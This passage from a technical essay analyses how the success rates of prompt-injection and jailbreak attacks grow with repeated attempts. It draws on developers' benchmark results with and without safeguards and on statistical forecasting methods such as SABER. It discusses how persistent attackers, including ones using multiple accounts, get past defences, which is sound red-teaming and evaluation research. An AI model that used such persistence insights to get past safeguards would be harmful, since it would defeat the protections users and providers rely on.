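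A company worried about ordinary users, who ask only once, should compare defences by ASR@1. This is the average p, so it also determines how many harmful answers to expect in total. If a million harmful requests are drawn from the tested population and each is sent once, Defence A from the earlier example will let through about 20,000 and Defence B about 100,000.

ASR@1 also ranks defences correctly for an attacker who tries many different requests and doesn't care which one works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives this case separately. When every attempt uses a freshly drawn request, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − average p)^k, which doesn't depend on the spread of p. With 50 attempts, such an attacker succeeds at least once with probability 64% against A and 99.5% against B, so A is safer. If the attacker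 instead makes all 50 attempts on one particular request, the probability is 64% against A but only 10% against B, so B is safer.

For an attacker who wants one specific answer, k should be the number of attempts that person can make, which depends on price, rate limits and account suspensions. If a provider reliably stopped every attacker after five attempts, A would remain the better choice, but an attacker with several accounts could get past the crossing at six. NIST lists testing with repeated attempts among the lessons from its experiments on agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, because it may give more realistic results.

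A developer can also report more than one measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still succeed in most scenarios. A reader who saw only the first measure would have thought the model much harder to break.

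Some threats call for the opposite measure, the share of prompts on which all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts, this is the average of p^k, which depends mostly on prompts with p close to 100%. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the measure for AI agents in jobs such as customer service, where one success in ten tries is of little use. The measure also suits an attacker who builds a jailbreak into a product or sells it to others, and so needs it to work every time. Against such an attacker, Defence A is far better than B, scoring 0.04% against 10% at two attempts, and its relative lead grows with k. The no-reversal condition also applies to this measure, because p^k rises with p.

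Ranking models by how often they succeed at least once can give a sharply different order from ranking them by how often they succeed every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of tasks with at least one success, 93.9%, but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks completed every time, 47.5%. These tasks test ability, so a high score is good, but the arithmetic is the same when the attempts are attacks.

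Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the strict measure to jailbreaks, counting one as successful only if a judge model called it harmful in all of up to ten evaluations. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the order of the attacks. This is weak evidence on whether attacks keep the same order when they have to work repeatedly. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, and the decline came from the judge's inconsistency, since it disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge.

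## Do rankings of models and defences reverse as attempts increase?

In developers' published tests, several rankings reverse between one attempt and 200. Each reversal rests on a net change of one to three test scenarios, too few to rule out chance. More often, the model or defence that leads at one attempt still leads after many, or the two end up level.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic's system cards, so the evidence is mainly about one developer's models and safeguards. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in early 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts.

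### The tests behind the figures

The cards give success rates at several attempt counts for prompt injection against AI agents. Anthropic uses three tests from Gray Swan, a security company:

- The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 19 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from attacks that people found in a public contest. Its results cover 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
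- The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark has 28 newer scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and its results cover 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Anthropic introduced it in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 because recent Claude models resisted nearly everything in ART.
- Shade is an automated attacker that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. It makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, or on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a graphical interface.

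Shade's figure for "1 attempt" is an average over all 200 attempts. One attempt at each of 14 scenarios could not produce a rate such as 17.8%, and Anthropic's later cards give the same figures as the share of all attempts that succeeded. Averaging makes the figure more precise, but it may also raise it above the success rate on a true first try, because Shade can refine its attacks between attempts.

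### Models compared at one attempt and at many

The table compares pairs of models without Anthropic's additional safeguards. The IPI figures come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the ART figures from its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Shade figures from its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

| Models and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.2%, 0.5% | 2.0%, 5.5% (15 attempts) | Same |
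| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 0.2%, 3.1% | 2.0%, 20.0% (15 attempts) | Same |
| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, ART | 0.1%, 0.1% | 4.8%, 9.6% (100 attempts) | Level, then apart |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Shade, coding | 2.3%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 57.5% (200 attempts) | Reversed by 1 scenario in 40 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Shade, interface | 19.0%, 35.4% | 92.9%, 85.7% (200 attempts) | Reversed by 1 scenario in 14 |
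| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, Shade, interface | 7.1%, 12.0% | 50.0%, 42.9% (200 attempts) | Reversed by 1 scenario in 14 |

Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows from 0.3 percentage points at one attempt to 3.5 within 15, while attacks remain about 2.5 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8. But a 3.5-point gap is equivalent to only about one of the 28 scenarios, so a few scenarios could account for the whole lead. Suppose 4.2% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on two scenarios where none succeeded against Opus 5, and the models performed equally on the other 26. The gap would then be 0.3 points at one attempt and 3.4 within 15, almost exactly as published. Having 1,130 attacks doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all target the same 28 scenarios.

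The tie on ART may come from rounding. If p were 0.05% on every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 4.9% of the time, and if p were 0.10%, 9.5% of the time. These figures are close to the measured rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 respectively, and both values of p round to 0.1%. Mythos 5 may therefore already have been ahead at one attempt, by too little to show in the single-attempt column.

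Opus 4.7's lead on coding did shrink, whether or not the order truly reversed. Shade succeeded three times as often per attempt against Opus 4.8, yet it eventually broke 24 of the 40 scenarios with Opus 4.7 and 23 with Opus 4.8. Dividing the attempt rate by the share of scenarios broken gives the average success rate on the scenarios that broke:

average p on broken scenarios = share of attempts that succeeded ÷ share of scenarios broken

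This comes to 3.9% for Opus 4.7 and 12.2% for Opus 4.8. Shade needed more attempts against Opus 4.7, but 200 were usually enough to succeed against either model. With safeguards on, Shade still succeeded less often against Opus 4.7 than against Opus 4.8, at 0.4% compared with 2.1% after one attempt and 25.0% compared with 37.5% after 200.

### What the curves show about concentration

Attack success rates over many attempts can show whether a model's failures are spread evenly across scenarios or concentrated in some of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one attempt would succeed 38% of the time in 10 attempts and 99% of the time in 100.

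A simple split between vulnerable and resistant scenarios fits much better. If p were 7.5% on 63% of the scenarios and zero on the rest, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The resistant scenarios may not be completely safe, since some might break after thousands of attempts. Correlated attempts could produce a similar curve, because an attacker who keeps trying variants of one failed idea gains less from each new try.

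The choice of attacks also affects these figures. Anthropic later corrected some of the benchmark's grading and reported 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts against hidden instructions alone. The 63% therefore probably covers direct injections and jailbreaks as well as hidden instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the IPI benchmark were also concentrated in some scenarios. Its attack success rate was 3.1% at one attempt. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, that would rise to 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Partly for this reason, the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times that for Opus 5 at one attempt but 10 times at 15 attempts, which still left Opus 5 far ahead.

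### Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards while the model operated a graphical interface. The safeguards were mainly classifiers that detect likely injections and alert the model. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, Shade had these success rates:

| Measure | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (11 of 14 scenarios) |
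| Success rate with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% (8 of 14 scenarios) |
| Safeguards' advantage in points | 8.1 | 21.4 |
| Ratio of the two success rates | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The ranking stays the same, but the safeguards' advantage grows in percentage points and shrinks as a ratio. A company could truthfully report that the safeguards prevent 46% of successful attacks, based on the first column, or 27%, based on the second.

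The ratio has to shrink somewhat because no success rate can exceed 100%. The rate with safeguards is 57.1% at 200 attempts, so the rate without them could be at most 1.75 times as high. Counting the scenarios that withstood all 200 attempts avoids this ceiling and makes the safeguards look better, since that number doubled from three to six with safeguards.

The safeguards also lowered the average p on the scenarios that still broke, from about 23% to 17%. This helps against an attacker who gets one try, but hardly against a persistent one. At 17% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within four tries.

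The difference at 200 attempts is three scenarios. Even if those were the only scenarios whose outcome changed, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25, far from significant. But the safeguards lowered the success rate at both 1 and 200 attempts in all six cases Anthropic tested (three models at two thinking settings each). These cases share the same scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

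The absolute rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic notes that the attacker was optimised against Claude, the scenarios were simplified and the model could always find the injected text. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts on the coding scenarios, with or without safeguards, so that test could not rank the model with safeguards against the model without them.

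### Safeguards that lost their lead

In six of Anthropic's cards, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, Shade's results allow 38 comparisons with and without safeguards in which at least one attack succeeded. The safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts in 35 of them. After 200 attempts, protected models had fewer broken scenarios in 22 of those 35 comparisons, the same number in seven and more in six. The six reversals were:

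| Model and test | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, interface, extended thinking | 14.2%, 9.1% | 12, 13 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5, interface, standard thinking | 28.4%, 18.9% | 12, 13 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, interface, with thinking | 7.1%, 5.1% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.6, interface, with thinking | 12.0%, 6.2% | 6, 9 of 14 |
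| Sonnet 4.6, interface, without thinking | 14.4%, 6.3% | 9, 11 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with thinking | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8, 11 of 40 |

The Sonnet 4.5 rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. These results don't appear in the later test with a stronger attacker, where the safeguards lowered Sonnet 4.5's rates at both budgets.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic traced the reversal to one scenario, in which Shade succeeded in none of 200 attempts without safeguards and one of 200 with them. This difference is weak evidence that the safeguards changed the success rate. If the success rate were 0.1% per attempt both with and without safeguards, each run of 200 attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success, and there would be a 30% chance that only one of the two runs had any.

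Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 reversal with a paired permutation test, which shuffles the "with safeguards" and "without safeguards" labels within each scenario to see how large a difference chance would produce. The p-value was about 0.45, so a difference this large would be common even if the safeguards did nothing.

Sonnet 4.6 with thinking has the largest reversal on the interface test. The safeguards halved the share of successful attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from six to nine. The average success rate per attempt on broken scenarios fell from 28% to about 10%. A change like this would make the budget curves with and without safeguards cross, but three extra scenarios are too few to establish that it is real.

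The wider pattern in the Opus 4.8 card is harder to dismiss. Across eight interface comparisons, the safeguards raised the number of broken scenarios in five and lowered it in none. Two of the five were for Opus 4.7, where the share of successful attempts also rose slightly. If the comparisons were independent, all five changes would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. The comparisons use the same 14 scenarios, however, so the true probability is probably higher. On the coding test, which has 40 scenarios, the safeguards lowered the number of broken scenarios in 14 of 16 comparisons across the cards.

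The published counts are not always consistent. For Mythos Preview with thinking and safeguards, Anthropic reports three broken scenarios out of 14 in the Opus 4.8 card and two in the next card, although both cards give the share of successful attempts as 0.32%. The comparison at 200 attempts is a tie if the count is three, but the safeguards do better if it is two.

### Attempts by people and by adaptive programs

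Public competitions collect far more attempts, but from attackers of very different skill. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated during the contest.

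This doesn't show that the models would keep their order on ASR@k, because the competition's rate is an average over all attempts. Participants also chose their own scenarios, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest could not count as successes.

A change in who takes part can reverse such a ranking. Suppose skilled attackers succeed in 20% of attempts against model X and 10% against model Y, while novices succeed in 1% against X and 2.5% against Y. X has the lower overall rate (2.9% against 3.3%) if skilled attackers make a tenth of the attempts, but Y does (4.0% against 4.8%) if they make a fifth. If novices gave up sooner than skilled attackers, the order could change as the contest went on, even if neither model's resistance to either group changed.

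Gray Swan has also run smaller contests for Anthropic, with 12 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the two models tied for first place in the Sonnet 5 contest, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against each. In Shade's coding tests, 0.31% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. The attackers and scenarios both differed, so the number of attempts alone can't explain why the models tied in one test but not the other.

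*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used a much larger set of 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated jailbreaks. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Most of the successes that remained after this check came from attacks that adapted over several rounds, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. A hundred tries with a fixed disguise are therefore a much weaker test than a hundred rounds of an adaptive attack, even though k is 100 in both cases.

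A test with 7,826 requests could settle many questions that a test with 14 scenarios can't. At a success rate near 10%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 7,826 independent requests, compared with 8 points with 14 scenarios.

### A claim that models change rank

Two papers by Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, come closest to claiming directly that repeated sampling reorders models. They compare GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. Each model gave three responses per prompt at temperature zero, then up to 100 in a separate test. The requests were ordinary repeats, and no attacker adapted between them.

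*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a "systematic re-ranking of models" but gives no ranks and doesn't name any model that moved. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the milder claim that models with similar scores on a few responses can differ more on many. The papers also give different numbers of prompts, about 225 in the first and about 90 in the second.

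If some models did change places, the reason might be a difference in scoring rather than the number of responses. The ranking from three responses uses AIR-BENCH scores, which give half marks for some responses. The deeper test counts every unsafe or incoherent response as a failure, including gibberish. With 100 responses per prompt, counting gibberish raised GPT-OSS's failure rate from 1.7% to 7.8% but left Gemma's at 19.5%. Gemma's rate was therefore 11 times GPT-OSS's without gibberish and 2.5 times with it.

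Chance could also have changed some models' ranks. With three responses per prompt, three of the four models had failure rates between about 7% and 11%. For a rate of 9% on 90 prompts, random variation between responses alone gives a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points. Two models a point or two apart could easily swap places when the evaluator collects more responses.

Broadwater also reports that failure probabilities rose with the number of responses before levelling off, and concludes that small samples systematically underestimate risk. An average failure rate should not behave this way, because more responses only reduce the spread around the true rate. Individual runs can start below that rate and rise, or start above it and fall. Broadwater is more careful in the longer paper, noting that the averaged estimates are already above zero at one response and then shift until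 they settle.

The share of prompts with at least one failure, which is ASR@k for ordinary requests, rises with more responses. For all four models, Broadwater found fewer failure-free prompts in the deeper test than with three responses. To show that the ranking reverses, the papers would need to rank the models by this share at both 3 and 100 responses, using the same definition of failure.

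## Can results from a few attempts predict the ranking at many?

Anthropic's published tests stop at 200 attempts per scenario, and most evaluations use far fewer, but an automated attacker can make thousands. An evaluator who can run only k₀ attempts per prompt has to predict ASR@k for larger k. When attempts are independent, researchers can now predict it to within a few percentage points for k about ten times k₀. They have hardly tested whether these forecasts also predict changes in the ranking.

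### Within the recorded attempts

When k is no larger than k₀, the evaluator can estimate ASR@k with the same exact formula used for budget curves. For each prompt, the formula gives the chance that a random group of k recorded attempts contains at least one success (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. That paper used the formula to estimate pass@k, which is the same quantity as ASR@k except that an attempt succeeds when the program is correct.

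The estimate is right on average for every k up to k₀, but it gets noisier as k grows. At k = k₀, the recorded attempts form a single group, so each prompt's estimate is either 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance at k = 1 and k = k₀. For a prompt with p = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Averaging over 159 such prompts reduces the 48 points to 3.8.

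Beyond k₀ the formula stops working, because nobody can choose 200 attempts out of 100.

### Why observed rates predict too little

A simple way to extrapolate to k attempts is to put each prompt's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k and average over the prompts. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average.

Prompts with no recorded success cause most of the error. Suppose p is 0.5% on a prompt and the evaluator makes 100 attempts. There is a 61% chance that all of them fail. The observed rate is then zero, so the simple method predicts that the prompt will never succeed. The true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%, but averaged over many such prompts, the simple method predicts an ASR@1,000 of about 39%.

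A prompt with just one success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of 1%, so its forecast chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.996% under the simple method. When k is ten times k₀, the method's forecast is therefore practically the same as the measured ASR@k₀, which amounts to assuming that no further prompts will break.

### How SABER works

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the study that found two attacks swapping places on GPT-4.1-mini, also proposes a forecasting method called SABER. Instead of estimating p separately for each prompt, SABER estimates how p is spread over all of them:

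1. Try each prompt k₀ times and count the successes, s.
2. Assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution with unknown parameters α and β.
3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The probability of s successes on a prompt is (k₀ choose s) × B(s + α, k₀ − s + β) ÷ B(α, β), where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. For large k, the result is close to a simple law:

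ASR@k ≈ 1 − C·k^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β.

The third step handles the prompts that never succeeded. Zero successes in 100 attempts are evidence that p is low, and the rest of the data help estimate how low. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates would treat p as exactly zero for those prompts.

The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is C·k^(−α), so a larger α means the ASR grows faster. One sentence in the paper mistakenly says the reverse. The same α shapes the Beta distribution near zero, where its density is proportional to p^(α − 1). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share shrinks as a power of k only if the density of p near zero also follows a power law, and that each exponent determines the other.

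SABER's most accurate version replaces C with a measurement. The evaluator already knows ASR@k₀, so the curve can start from there:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@k₀) × (k₀ ÷ k)^α

For the Augmentation attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α is 0.37, and the attack succeeds on about 77% of requests within 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it should still fail on 0.1^0.37, or 43%, of the remaining requests. That gives an ASR@1,000 of about 90%, and the measured figure was 92.6%.

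### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested SABER on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. In each combination, they gave it a random 100 of the 10,000 attempts recorded for each of the 159 requests. Its forecasts of ASR@1,000 missed the true value by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

Smaller budgets also gave useful forecasts. From 10 attempts per request, SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. The true figure was 93.3%, and the simple method predicted 70.6%. With 100 attempts on only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.9 points.

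SABER's forecast was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in 2, so a developer who relied on it would usually be slightly too optimistic. The assumption of a Beta distribution also failed a statistical check in two combinations and was borderline in a third.

### Did the forecasts get the order right?

For a ranking, the size of a prediction error matters less than whether it changes the order. Comparing three attacks in pairs, for each combination of two models and two judges, gives 12 pairs to put in order at 1,000 attempts. Going by the published averages, SABER ordered 11 of them correctly. The simple method ordered all 12 correctly, even though its errors were seven times as large.

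The simple method scored perfectly because its forecast is nearly the same as the measured ASR@100, and none of the 12 pairs changed order between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Assuming that the leader at 100 attempts would stay ahead would also have scored 12 out of 12. Learning-curve forecasts have the same problem, since they often predict the order no better than assuming the current leader will stay ahead.

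SABER's one mistake was to predict a reversal that did not happen. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with one of the judges, the attack Jailbreak-R1 led Augmentation by about 87% to 81% at 100 attempts. SABER predicted that Augmentation would lead by 96.40% to 96.37% at 1,000 attempts, but Jailbreak-R1 still led, by 98.7% to 97.6%. The forecast was effectively a tie, because each figure varied by about a percentage point between repeated runs. It also involved the combination that the Beta distribution fitted worst.

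The real swap in this study, between ADV-LLM and Augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, had happened by 15 attempts. SABER used 100 attempts in the main test, so it did not have to forecast the swap. The paper reports the swap as an observation, and its appendix does not test whether SABER could have predicted it.

The fitted distributions are consistent with the idea that a few attempts can predict the ranking at many, since the budget curves they imply cross at the ninth attempt. The two curves stay within two points of each other from the seventh attempt to the eleventh, so a small error in either fit would move the crossing by several attempts. This check is retrospective because the paper does not restrict the fits to attempts made before the swap. A proper test would use the existing data to fit both distributions to the first five attempts, then check whether and where the predicted curves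 cross.

### Where two predicted curves cross

The anchored formula gives a predicted crossing directly. Let A₁ and A₂ be the ASR@k₀ of two defences, and α₁ and α₂ their fitted exponents. At the crossing, k*, the two unbroken shares are equal:

(1 − A₁) × (k₀ ÷ k*)^α₁ = (1 − A₂) × (k₀ ÷ k*)^α₂

Solving for k* gives:

k* = k₀ × [(1 − A₁) ÷ (1 − A₂)]^(1 ÷ (α₁ − α₂))

Suppose attackers have broken 30% of requests under Defence 1 and 40% under Defence 2 after 100 attempts. Defence 1 is ahead, but it will eventually lose its lead if its α is larger than Defence 2's. In the table, α₁ varies and α₂ is fixed at 0.2, which gives Defence 2 an ASR@1,000 of 62.1%.

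| α₁ | Predicted crossing (attempts) | Defence 1's ASR@1,000 | Defence 1's advantage at 1,000 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 167 | 77.9% | −15.7 |
| 0.4 | 216 | 72.1% | −10.0 |
| 0.3 | 467 | 64.9% | −2.8 |
| 0.25 | 2,182 | 60.6% | +1.5 |
| 0.2 | never | 55.8% | +6.3 |

The crossing point is so sensitive because its formula divides by the difference between two estimates. When α₁ falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the crossing point moves from 467 attempts to more than 2,000, while the advantage at 1,000 attempts changes by only about four points. An evaluator who knows roughly how many attempts an attacker can make should therefore forecast the advantage at that number, with an error range, and treat the crossing point as a rough guide.

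Estimates of α are seldom precise enough to locate a crossing. The variance formula in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* gives α a standard error of about 0.05 for 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, when the true values are α = 0.4 and β = 4. If two defences have independent errors of that size, the difference between their α estimates has a standard error of about 0.07. A measured difference of 0.1 would be compatible with both a crossing before 200 attempts and no crossing. Errors in A₁ and A₂ add to the uncertainty.

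The researchers did test a related forecast, the number of attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, giving errors of 4% to 19%. These forecasts extended to at most about 2.4 times the number of attempts in the data, and each used only one curve, whereas predicting a crossing requires two. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the predicted crossing a long way.

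### Other work on predicting pass@k

Kazdan and colleagues developed the same statistical model a few months earlier while studying mathematics and programming as well as jailbreaks. They compared it with the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends it to larger k. That method is flawed because all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The line can also predict a pass@k above 100%.

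A straight line can also fit the recorded range well and be wrong beyond it. Suppose the unbroken share after k attempts is 0.9·k^(−1) + 0.1·k^(−0.1). Over the first ten attempts, most of the decline comes from the first term, which shrinks quickly. On log-log axes, a line through the unbroken shares at 1 and 10 attempts predicts an ASR of 99.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 94.9%, because by then the slowly shrinking second term makes up almost all of the unbroken share.

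Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems, and predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from a small part of them. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods across the models and datasets they tried. They also changed how attempts are allocated, giving each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by fewest attempts. By their formula for a simpler estimator, the prompts that should get the most attempts have a success rate per attempt, p, near 1/(2k), which is 0.05% when k is 1,000. Further attempts on a prompt that already succeeds a quarter of the time add almost nothing to the forecast's accuracy.

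When more prompts are available, the evaluator also has to choose between adding prompts and making more attempts on each. In SABER's simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. One attempt per prompt can't be used to estimate α, however many prompts there are, because it measures only the average p and not its spread.

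In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can describe a benchmark with separate groups of easy and hard tasks. They tested it on 104 sets of results from mathematics and science questions, with 80 recorded attempts per task. From 5 attempts per task, they predicted two quantities at 60 attempts: the chance that all 60 succeed, and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. Depending on the dataset, the simple method missed by 13 to 15 points on average and the mixture by 1.4 to 6.6. But for k within the recorded attempts, the exact formula was more accurate than the mixture in every comparison, so they recommend fitting a distribution only for k beyond the data.

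On a benchmark of 30 tasks with 5 attempts each, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. Intervals that wide would not separate most adjacent models in a ranking. The dataset with by far the smallest errors had 3,600 questions. Having more questions makes the distribution of p easier to estimate, but the models and difficulty also differed, which may have affected the errors.

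### A test at 10,000 attempts

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) checked SABER's Beta distribution over a much longer range. The attack adds random noise to the numerical form of a harmful prompt, so each attempt is a slightly different variation. Biroli fitted the Beta distribution to results from 100 variations of each of 400 prompts, then compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 variations on two Qwen models. The predicted share of unbroken prompts was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. Biroli's own formula, in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 1.2.

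In Biroli's data, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Under a power law, the unbroken share would shrink with one fixed exponent, α. If exponents drift like this, and differently for each defence, the crossing formula will predict the reversal at the wrong number of attempts, even when both curves fit the recorded attempts well.

A factor of 1.7 can be negligible for an ASR, though. On the smaller model, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only after fewer than one prompt in a thousand remained unbroken. Two defences that differ only beyond that point are both broken for practical purposes. On the larger model, the formulas' accuracy began to differ within a few hundred attempts. Fitting Biroli's formula also used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, which is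 much more data than a small evaluation would have.

The same experiment shows how a fixed benchmark can bend a budget curve. SABER's law describes an unlimited population of prompts, which always contains some harder than any seen so far. But a benchmark of 400 prompts has a hardest one, and after all the others have broken, the unbroken share depends on that prompt alone and falls exponentially with further attempts. Biroli found this bend at roughly 100 attempts on the smaller model, and it came later when the set of prompts was larger. Comparing defences at a very high k on a small benchmark may therefore mean comparing them on a single prompt.

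### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A large deployment also exposes a model to requests that the evaluator never sampled. A test of 1,000 requests can easily miss one that is rare but almost certain to get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting, from a small sample, the highest p among many thousands of requests. Here the number of different requests grows, and p is measured for each one.

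The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The evaluator first measures p for every request in the sample and converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1 ÷ n) = a × score + b

Here 1 ÷ n is the share of requests with at least that score. The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

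For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

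Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To keep the experiment practical, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating responses. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

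The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In a smaller experiment with real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the extreme-value forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

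Jones and colleagues also directly tested whether they could forecast a ranking. A red teamer with a fixed budget can use Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write requests. They assumed that Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per request, and asked which model would find the request with the higher p. In one case, Sonnet's requests were more dangerous, and the danger also grew faster as the number of requests increased, but Haiku was the better choice because the red teamer could buy ten times as many requests with the same budget.

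Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Their accuracy was 79% when the true values of p differed by more than a factor of 100. The method therefore helps somewhat with ranking, mostly when the gap is that large. The comparison was between two sources of attacks on the same target, so it doesn't show how well the method would rank two defences.

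### Prompts that can never succeed

A Beta distribution cannot represent requests that a filter always blocks. The SABER paper therefore gives a corrected law for the case where a share π of the prompts can never succeed:

ASR@k ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C·k^(−α))

Estimating π is the difficult part. Suppose two defences fail easily on 70% of prompts. On the other 30%, p is exactly zero under the first defence and 0.1% under the second. After 100 attempts their ASRs are 70% and 73%, a gap that is hard to detect with 159 prompts. After 1,000 attempts they are 70% and 89%. The counts from the first 100 attempts would be almost the same for both defences, and so would any forecasts based on them.

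Kazdan and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which each attempt had a 30% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. When they divided the attempts equally, they could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, and their method predicted too many successes. Making more attempts at the tasks with no successes so far largely fixed this. An evaluator comparing two defences could likewise use the remaining attempts on the prompts that neither defence has failed on.

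### Attempts that affect each other

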